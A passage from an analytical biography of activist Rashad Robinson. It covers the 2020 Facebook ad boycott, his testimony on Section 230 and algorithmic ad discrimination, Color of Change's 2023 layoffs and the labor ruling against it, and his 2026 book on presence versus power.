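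The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue. Its 100 biggest advertisers spent $221.4 million from July 1 to July 29, compared with $251.4 million for the top 100 a year earlier, according to estimates in The New York Times' *More Than 1,000 Companies Boycotted Facebook. Did It Work?* (2020). Nine of them had formally joined the boycott, and those nine cut their spending from $26.2 million to about $500,000. But the top 100 supplied only about 16 percent of revenue, and Facebook had more than 9 million advertisers, as reported in Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020). Most were small businesses that a petition was unlikely to reach. By one estimate, 76 percent of the boycotters were advertising again in August. Color of Change never stopped advertising on Facebook. Robinson defended this by saying that the boycott was meant for companies and that his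 group could not do without the platform.

His Skoll Foundation biography, by contrast, credits him with "leading the $7 billion advertiser boycott of Facebook," and Sankofa repeats the figure. Adweek reported that Facebook took in $21.47 billion in the third quarter of 2020, up 22 percent from a year earlier. That is an average of about $7.2 billion a month, so a $7 billion boycott would have eliminated nearly all of July's revenue.

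The number probably comes from the stock market. On June 26, after Unilever joined the boycott, Facebook's shares fell 8.3 percent, taking $56 billion off the company's market value and $7.2 billion off Zuckerberg's personal fortune, according to *Mark Zuckerberg sheds $7 billion as Facebook shares plunge* (Datoo, 2020). Two days later, *Facebook loses $7 billion due to ad boycotts by big names* (Shindman, 2020) described the same loss as $7 billion in advertising. The biographies may have repeated this error or made it independently, but the figure does not measure withheld advertising.

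The boycott's effect on policy is harder to judge. Facebook widened its definition of banned hate speech in ads on the day its shares fell, and it banned blackface and Holocaust denial later that year. Zuckerberg said that new rules on voter suppression had been in development for months. Airbnb had made a similar claim about its audit, and Facebook about its publication date. Companies have an obvious reason to deny yielding to pressure, and campaigners have a reason to claim that it worked. Robinson called the boycott an "accelerator" of decisions that Facebook had put off. Murphy, who had spoken to more than 100 organizations and was better placed than most to judge, credited the audit, the boycott, the reaction to Floyd's killing and protests by Facebook's own staff. Jade Magnus Ogunnaike, a campaign director at Color of Change, told AdExchanger (2020) that the new civil-rights post was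 "somewhat of a start," but that it did not report to Zuckerberg, though the group had wanted it to.

That September, Robinson joined the Real Facebook Oversight Board, a panel of critics organized by the British journalist Carole Cadwalladr that had no authority over the company. Facebook's official Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, had not yet begun hearing cases, and the critics wanted scrutiny before the November election. By then Robinson was looking to Congress for new laws. He told The Advocate that the pressure on Facebook was partly a way to build support for them, since many existing laws predated social media.

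### The 2021 testimony

In 2021 Robinson co-chaired the Aspen Institute's Commission on Information Disorder with the journalist Katie Couric and Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency. The commission's final report, published that November, recommended giving researchers more access to platform data and narrowing platforms' immunity under Section 230, a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. The commission wanted to withdraw that immunity for paid advertising and for the platforms' own design features and recommendation systems.

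Robinson took this case to a House subcommittee on December 1. In *Testimony of Rashad Robinson, President of Color of Change* (2021), he argued that a few corporations controlled online commerce, content and social connection, and that their profits depended on harm that fell hardest on Black people. He also said Zuckerberg had lied to him personally. In 2020, Zuckerberg had told him that Facebook's data did not show the harms he described, but documents later released by the whistleblower Frances Haugen showed that the company's researchers were raising alarms at the time.

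He told the committee that a solution is "fake" if it shifts the burden to consumers, for example by asking them to read privacy notices and opt out. He also counted a solution as fake if it is "color blind" about a problem involving race, or if it relies on the companies' word, including their claims that they can regulate themselves or that the dispute is about free speech.

Robinson first proposed that Congress amend Section 230 to make platforms liable for harm from content they profit from and choose to amplify, and that it give agencies the money and civil-rights expertise to enforce the law. He compared platforms to drug companies, which are responsible for what they sell. He also called for independent inspection before release, as with a new drug or a car's emissions, and for privacy laws that would stop companies from collecting data to train discriminatory algorithms. His third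 remedy was antitrust action, which he called necessary but described in only a few lines.

### The evidence on ad delivery

Robinson also told the committee that Facebook's algorithms discriminated even when advertisers did not intend it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), one of the studies he cited, examined ad delivery, in which Facebook decides who within an advertiser's chosen audience sees an ad. Earlier reporting had dealt with targeting, in which the advertiser chooses who may see an ad. In 2016, for example, ProPublica revealed that housing advertisers could exclude Black users.

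The researchers spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. Facebook reports an ad's audience by gender but not by race, so they used North Carolina's voter records, which list race, to build audiences with white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They could then infer a viewer's race from the region where Facebook showed the ad.

An ad's budget alone changed who saw it. The same ad's audience was more than 55 percent men on a very low budget and less than 45 percent men on a high one, probably because women cost more to reach and advertisers with small budgets lose those auctions. The picture had a larger effect. With the same target audience, an ad for bodybuilding went mostly to men, while one for cosmetics went more than 90 percent to women. To test whether users' clicks caused this, the researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98 percent transparent,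 so that users saw a white square. Facebook still delivered them differently, which strongly suggests that its software was classifying the images itself.

The researchers then ran ads for eleven kinds of job with the same target audience and budget. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90 percent male and 72 percent white for lumber jobs, 85 percent female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75 percent Black for taxi driver jobs. Across the housing ads, the Black share of the audience ranged from 51 to over 72 percent. The researchers cautioned that these numbers described their own ads, not job or housing ads in general. The study is still good evidence for Robinson's claim, because the ads reached different audiences even though the advertiser's choices were identical. His phrase "ad-targeting algorithms" blurred one point, since a ban on targeting by race would not have prevented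 any of these results.

In 2019 Facebook settled with civil-rights groups and stopped letting housing, job and credit advertisers target by age, gender or ZIP code. The deal did not cover Facebook's use of algorithms to deliver ads, as the Justice Department pointed out in Claims Journal (2022). The department sued over housing ads in June 2022 and settled at once. According to its summary of the case, the penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. The company, now called Meta, also had to build a Variance Reduction System, under court oversight until June 2026.

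The system compares each group's share of an ad's showings with its share of all ads shown to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The "variance" is the percentage of the ad's showings that would have to move between groups to make those shares match. If men and women should each get 50 percent but get 40 and 60, the variance is 10 percent. When the variance is too high, the system adjusts the ad's bids. Meta had to keep the variance by race to 10 percent or less on 81 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 showings.

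Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* by running ads in pairs, with and without it. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the system reduced racial variance from over 10 percent to below 10 percent. However, ads run with the system reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12 percent more. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but in a smaller test with one ad, it barely changed the skew there. The legal target also has a gap, because it treats delivery as perfectly equal if 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times.

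These results support Robinson's distrust of voluntary promises, since the system worked where a court was checking it but hardly worked elsewhere. They give less support to his case for amending Section 230, because the government got the change under a 1968 housing law, although Meta settled before any court could rule on whether Section 230 protected it. State officials later obtained far more money, also without an amendment. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $16.8 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states over teenagers' addiction to social media, according to *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B* (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026).

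### Objections and the three bills

Robinson endorsed three bills at the hearing. The Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act would have removed immunity when a platform knowingly or recklessly recommended content that contributed to serious injury. The SAFE TECH Act would have removed it for paid content and several kinds of claims, including civil-rights claims. The Civil Rights Modernization Act, the narrowest of the three, dealt with targeted ads that break civil-rights law. None passed before that Congress ended in January 2023.

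The free-speech objection to such bills is that a platform facing lawsuits will delete anything risky, including lawful posts. In 2018 Congress made an exception to Section 230 for sex trafficking, and Craigslist responded by closing its personal ads. Robinson's own testimony supports this objection. He said that Instagram's automated moderation was more likely to disable Black users' accounts, often for talking about racism, and a company more afraid of being sued might well do this more. The First Amendment also protects most hateful or false speech, so losing immunity would often expose a platform to expensive lawsuits that it would eventually win.

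Robinson answered that free speech is a distraction. He argued that Congress can regulate design features that amplify harmful content without regulating what people say, and that Section 230 was never meant to override sixty years of civil-rights law. This is convincing for advertising, because a landlord has no right to hide a vacancy from Black renters and a platform has no good claim to do it for him. It is much less convincing for misinformation, because someone has to decide which posts are harmful before anyone can say that an algorithm amplified them.

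Inspection before release is harder to apply to platforms than to drugs, because a platform may change its software every day, while a drug stays the same after approval. Large companies can also pay for auditors and wait for permission more easily than new competitors can, so the second remedy could undermine the third. The malicious-algorithms bill exempted services with fewer than 5 million monthly users, but Robinson did not give a size threshold for inspections.

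### The Black Tech Agenda

Color of Change turned many of these ideas into a legislative platform the next year. The Black Tech Agenda has six parts: antitrust and small business, privacy, algorithmic accountability, broadband access, net neutrality, and disinformation. Like Robinson, it sets a "fake solution" beside a real one. In the part on disinformation, the fake solution is to "deal primarily with content liability" and keep the discussion about speech. The preferred solution is to regulate the algorithms that optimize for attention and to reduce monopoly power, which avoids some of the free-speech problems with Robinson's first remedy.

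Under the agenda, Congress would require regular, public and independent assessments of algorithms' effects on privacy and risk of discrimination. A federal evaluator, with staff who know both technology and civil rights, would carry out or verify the assessments. Companies would have to suspend a discriminatory algorithm, remove the risk and repair the harm already done. The privacy section would also let a new agency disable computer systems that companies built with illegally collected data.

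The agenda's examples are weaker than its proposals. It cites a 2019 article about an investigation into Apple's credit card to show that algorithms give women lower credit limits than men with the same income. But New York's financial regulator had closed that investigation in 2021 without finding unlawful discrimination. The agenda also doesn't say how large a disparity must be before a company has to suspend an algorithm. Meta's housing system shows that an audit's result can depend heavily on that threshold and on what the auditor counts.

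The agenda is the organization's text rather than Robinson's. It covers software that ranks, screens and scores people, not generative AI. In 2025, after Robinson had left, Color of Change joined the opposition to a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws.

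## Layoffs, resignation and later work, 2023 to 2026

Color of Change's staff unionized at the height of the organization's growth. On October 13, 2020, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild asked the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces private-sector labor law, to hold a union election among 65 employees across the country. The union withdrew the request about two weeks later, according to the NLRB's file. Color of Change says it recognized the union voluntarily, which would have made an election unnecessary. The two sides began negotiating a first contract but had not reached one four years later.

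### A budget built on 2020

The group's revenue had grown from $2.6 million in 2016 to $20.5 million in 2020, according to *Hard Times on the Social Change Frontlines*, The Connector's May 2023 analysis of troubled progressive groups. Black Enterprise's *‘Color of Change’ Under Fire After Staff Layoffs* reports more than $30 million in donations in the first half of 2020 alone. The two 2020 figures probably cover different parts of the organization.

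Then giving fell across the sector. The Connector cites a survey in which nonprofits' revenue dropped 4 percent in 2022. It also notes that ActBlue, the main Democratic fundraising platform, had about a quarter fewer donors in early 2023 than four years before. But Color of Change's cuts were much deeper. On June 23, 2023, its board chairs announced that they were cutting $23 million from a projected $43 million budget. They paused some recent projects and reduced salaries, most steeply at the top. Andre Banks, who chaired the Education Fund's board, admitted that "we did set a budget that was too ambitious."

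The group laid off staff three times that year, twice in the spring and again about a week after the board chairs' announcement. The union said the April 10 layoffs were illegal and filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board on May 3.

### Business Insider's reports

That May, Business Insider published the first report from Sean Campbell's investigation of the organization. Current and former insiders described accusations of sexual assault, bullying, harassment and gender discrimination, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofit News From Elsewhere Online*. They said that internal investigations repeatedly found no wrongdoing, and that the accused often left soon afterward, sometimes with praise from top management. The misconduct accusations were against other people, not Robinson, though as president he was responsible for how the organization handled complaints.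 A spokesperson said that the organization investigated complaints thoroughly, had held people accountable and had made the layoffs for financial reasons.

The Connector was more sympathetic to management. In May 2022, after the group dismissed a senior employee over allegations of sexual violence and misconduct, several senior directors asked the group to stop all outside work for at least two weeks so that staff could recover. The Connector doubted that an advocacy group could survive if it put its own healing ahead of its campaigns. It also blamed foundations for rewarding charismatic leaders over good managers and for giving large grants that run out after a few years.

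Business Insider's second report, in the summer, covered Color of Change's finances. Black Enterprise says the group was about $4 million short and owed some $9.7 million for consultants, office rent and furniture. International Business Times' account of the report cites two former employees. Ben O'Keefe, a media producer who worked at the group in 2019, said it spent about $25,000 an episode on a podcast with fewer than 300 listeners a month. Salaah Muhammad, a regional manager who lost his job in the spring, said it spent $200,000 on an event at Art Basel in Miami but turned down a $5,000 coat drive for homeless people in Minneapolis.

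Some of these figures are uncertain. Muhammad and another person put the cost of carnivals on Martha's Vineyard at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Color of Change said its event there cost $7,000. Planning and budget documents showed payments of at least $28,697.37, about four times the organization's figure but far below Muhammad's. Muhammad had been laid off and had reason to be angry, but he may still be right about the loose accounting he described.

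Robinson's own pay drew criticism. International Business Times says he received more than $485,000 in 2019, including a $73,000 bonus, and that this was nearly $125,000 above the comparable salary at the NAACP. The Connector gives $458,000, twice what he earned in 2016, and calls that level probably unsustainable, even allowing for the cost of living in New York and his need for private security. The higher figure is about 2 percent of the $23 million that the board had to cut, so his pay can explain the staff's resentment much better than it explains the shortfall. Many current and former employees also told Business Insider that Robinson used the group's resources to promote himself. That claim is harder to judge, because a campaign that depends on publicity needs a well-known spokesman.

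Outsiders could not check much of this at the time because Color of Change had not released its charitable filings for 2021 and 2022. The delay may have been routine, since such filings usually take about two years to become public and the tax authorities had a pandemic backlog.

### The labor ruling

The NLRB's lawyers prosecute an employer before an administrative law judge when they think a union's charge has merit. In this case, the judge ruled on September 23, 2024, that Color of Change had broken the law by not bargaining with the union before any of the three rounds of layoffs. *Nonprofit's Layoffs Were Illegal, NLRB Judge Says* (Banks, 2024) reported the decision the next day.

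Once a union represents a group of workers, the employer must negotiate with it over pay, hours and working conditions, even before there is a contract. The Supreme Court held in 1962 that an employer violates this duty if it changes any of these on its own during negotiations. It generally has to leave them as they are until the two sides agree or reach a genuine deadlock. Without this rule, an employer could cut jobs, including those of the union's supporters, while the union was still negotiating to protect those jobs.

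Color of Change could lay off staff if it ran out of money, but it first had to notify the union and bargain in good faith. The union might have proposed furloughs or deeper pay cuts to save some jobs, or negotiated over severance and the order of layoffs. The group's financial trouble was not much of a defense, because the judge was deciding how it had made the cuts, not whether it needed them. The NewsGuild's *Color Of Change ordered to reinstate illegally laid off workers* overstates the rule by describing any layoff before a first contract as illegal.

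The judge ordered Color of Change to reinstate the workers and pay their lost wages and benefits, with interest. Sources disagree about how many people this covered. The NewsGuild, the national union, says 54. Its local branch, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, says 49 union members lost their jobs across the three rounds of layoffs. Business Insider also reported 49, but it counted staff rather than union members, and only in the third round. The matching figures are probably a coincidence or a mix-up, and 49 is not a reliable total for everyone who lost a job in 2023.

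The union's more serious complaint was that management singled out the employees leading the contract talks. The judge's decision does not establish this. The NLRB's docket for the case, *Colorofchange.org d/b/a Color Of Change*, lists two allegations, and both concern the duty to bargain rather than punishment for union activity, which is a separate violation.

The NewsGuild announced that the Board had given Color of Change 14 days to comply. But a judge's order does not bind an employer that appeals to the Board in time, and Color of Change appealed on November 4, 2024. The people it had laid off went unpaid in the meantime. Color of Change had hired Seyfarth Shaw, a large law firm that the union calls notoriously anti-labor. Action Network's *Tell Color of Change to follow the law*, a later letter from the union's supporters, accuses the group of refusing to reinstate or pay anyone.

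The union's supporters wrote that letter after mid-December 2025, more than a year after the appeal. It is unclear whether the Board upheld the judge's order, or whether the workers received back pay or got their jobs back.

### Resignation and succession

On October 16, 2024, about three weeks after the judge's decision, the news site Prism ran an article headlined "Color Of Change president resigns following NLRB ruling on layoffs," which Wikipedia cites in its entry on Robinson. "Following" means only that he resigned after the ruling, not necessarily because of it. He left that December.

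The employees' union, the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, said that employees "overwhelmingly demanded" in October that Robinson step down, and that the organization prepared a six-figure severance for him while claiming to be financially unstable. It accused him of financial mismanagement and of caring more about his social status than about the organization. On November 15 management had announced a fourth round of layoffs, to take effect by the end of the year. The union said these would bring its losses to 66 members.

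Robinson's side is much less detailed. His publisher's biography says he led the group for nearly fourteen years and turned it from a start-up into a national force, but omits the labor case and the resignation. The board had accepted some blame in 2023, when Banks said "we" had set the budget. That does not clear Robinson, who ran the organization and would normally have had a large part in planning its spending. But the directors approved the plan and were supposed to supervise him.

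The timing makes it likely that the ruling and the staff's demand contributed to his departure, but it does not show whether he chose to go or the board pushed him out. The severance doesn't settle this either, because boards offer such payments both to leaders they want to remove and to leaders they are sorry to lose. A six-figure payment was not necessarily generous, since it could amount to less than three months of his 2019 pay. The union said that the organization had prepared the payment, not that he had received it.

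In July 2024, Robinson promoted Portia Allen-Kyle, a lawyer who had served in the Biden administration, to be the group's first managing director. Color Of Change (2024) said she had run his office's daily operations and then the external affairs department. The organization later chose Nadine Smith as president and chief executive, according to Path Megazine's *Civil Rights Leader Nadine Smith Named President and CEO*.

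The labor dispute continued under new leadership. In the Action Network letter, the union alleges that Color of Change illegally fired two more employees on December 16, 2025, a year after Robinson left. The dispute is therefore hard to blame on his personality alone.

### *From Presence to Power*

Robinson now runs Rashad Robinson Advisors, which advises foundations, nonprofits and leaders in media, politics, government and business on strategy. He writes a weekly newsletter, *How We Win*, and hosts *Freedom Table*, a conversation series on NewsOne, a news site for Black readers. Its episodes have covered voter suppression and "copaganda," entertainment or news that flatters the police, as he argued *Cops* did. In the July 2026 episode, the organizer Alicia Garza hosted in his place and interviewed him and LaTosha Brown, co-founder of the Black Voters Matter Fund, about the ideas in his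 new book.

Penguin Random House published *From Presence to Power* on July 28, 2026. The publisher describes presence as marches, hashtags and headlines, which create urgency but do not change the rules (Penguin Random House, 2026). In the article *'Freedom Table' With Rashad Robinson*, Robinson (2026) says presence and power need not be opposed, because visibility can be a step toward power. He considers it a mistake to stop at visibility, and thinks social media makes this mistake easier because views and likes feel like leverage even when no institution has changed.

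His main example is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Black residents were the majority, and the city's food, music and customs were unmistakably theirs. When the levees broke, the government all but abandoned them and news coverage portrayed them as looters. Meanwhile, Robinson writes, Mike Pence, then a congressman, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, divided the city into pieces they could privatize. Despite the prominence of Black culture in the city, no politician, company or news outlet "was nervous about disappointing Black people."

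Robinson's account of the privatization skips a step. A congressman and a think tank can propose such plans, but other officials have to adopt them. His contrast still holds, because Pence and Heritage were nearly invisible to the public but had access to the people who made the decisions. New Orleans also had a Black mayor in 2005. By Robinson's reasoning, even elected office can amount to mere presence if someone else controls the money and the rules, so his distinction is more demanding than one between protest and politics.

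Organizers can use the remark about nervousness to ask who would worry about letting them down. But making people nervous is slightly different from being able to change rules, and it is useful only if those people can change the rule in question. Coca-Cola was nervous enough in 2012 to leave ALEC within a day of Color of Change's public campaign against it, but the voter-ID laws stayed in force.

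The book combines exercises for readers with stories about Robinson's dealings with Mark Zuckerberg and Senator Chuck Schumer, among others. He warns that nobody can undo present injustices in three simple steps. He also criticizes his own side. Amanpour and Company's *Losing More Than We're Winning* (2026), a television interview from July 17, is subtitled "How the Left Confused Presence with Power."

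The *Amsterdam News* column "Rashad Robinson talks social change strategy in new book" (2026) calls the book a must-read and a practical roadmap. The columnist introduces Robinson as a "dear friend and colleague," so the column is an endorsement rather than an independent review.

### Media consolidation, technofeudalism and AI

That August, Robinson applied the book's argument to the film industry in *The Hollywood Gerrymander*, an article for *The Nation* (Robinson, 2026). Paramount Skydance was trying to buy Warner Bros. Discovery for roughly $80 billion, which would put two major studios and CNN under David Ellison, whose father, Larry, is close to officials in the Trump administration. Robinson compared the merger to drawing election districts so that one side cannot lose. He argued that fewer owners would decide which stories get made, and the result would look like the audience's choice.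 He linked the merger to *Louisiana v. Callais*, the Supreme Court decision that spring which, in his words, "gutted what remained" of the Voting Rights Act's protection against racially discriminatory maps.

The comparison is useful for thinking about who gets to approve a film, but it describes viewers' choices less well, since they can cancel a subscription and watch something else, while voters have to move to change districts. Robinson also argued that a good part of the purpose of consolidation is deciding whom to exclude. He offered no evidence that this was Paramount's purpose, and companies have many financial reasons to merge.

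In arguing for caring about Hollywood, Robinson gives presence more credit than the book's title might suggest. He wrote that culture changes first and the law follows, noting that *Will & Grace*, a comedy with gay lead characters, was popular while voters were still rejecting same-sex marriage. This was also the premise of his work at GLAAD. The order of events does not prove that television changed the law. He also said Sidney Poitier was the top box-office draw of 1968 in a country that had not passed the Fair Housing Act, which is slightly off because Congress passed the act that April.

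Robinson wanted to fight consolidation the way he had fought his corporate campaigns. He argued that studios depend on audiences, subscribers and workers, and that people can use that dependence as leverage if they act together. He cited Penguin Random House's attempt to buy Simon & Schuster, which authors and agents had opposed and which failed in 2022. (Penguin Random House is now his publisher.) However, the government had to sue to stop that deal, and the Paramount case shows the risk of relying on officials. When Robinson wrote, a dozen states led by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had won a freeze on the merger, and a trial was due in 2027. Bonta later settled, and a headline collected in The American Prospect's *Warner Bros. Discovery* asked why he would settle "when he's winning."

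In the same article, Robinson briefly mentioned AI, crediting the Hollywood writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 with "the first real guardrails on AI and streaming pay." He treated AI as a question of who has bargaining power at work, consistent with his view that rules come from organized pressure rather than companies' goodwill. The comment is also awkward given his own record as an employer, because the strikers won those protections through collective bargaining, and the labor judge had found that Color of Change failed to bargain before its layoffs.

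The Breakfast Club's *Rashad Robinson Talks ‘From Presence to Power’* (2026), a radio interview from July 29, lists "technofeudalism" among its subjects, along with Trump and Black representation. The economist Yanis Varoufakis popularized the word for the idea that technology platforms now act more like feudal lords than market competitors, charging everyone else for access to territory they control. Robinson made a similar complaint to Congress in 2021, when he said that a few corporations controlled online commerce and social connection, but the show's summary doesn't describe his argument in the interview. He has no known statement on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, or on catastrophic risk from AI.
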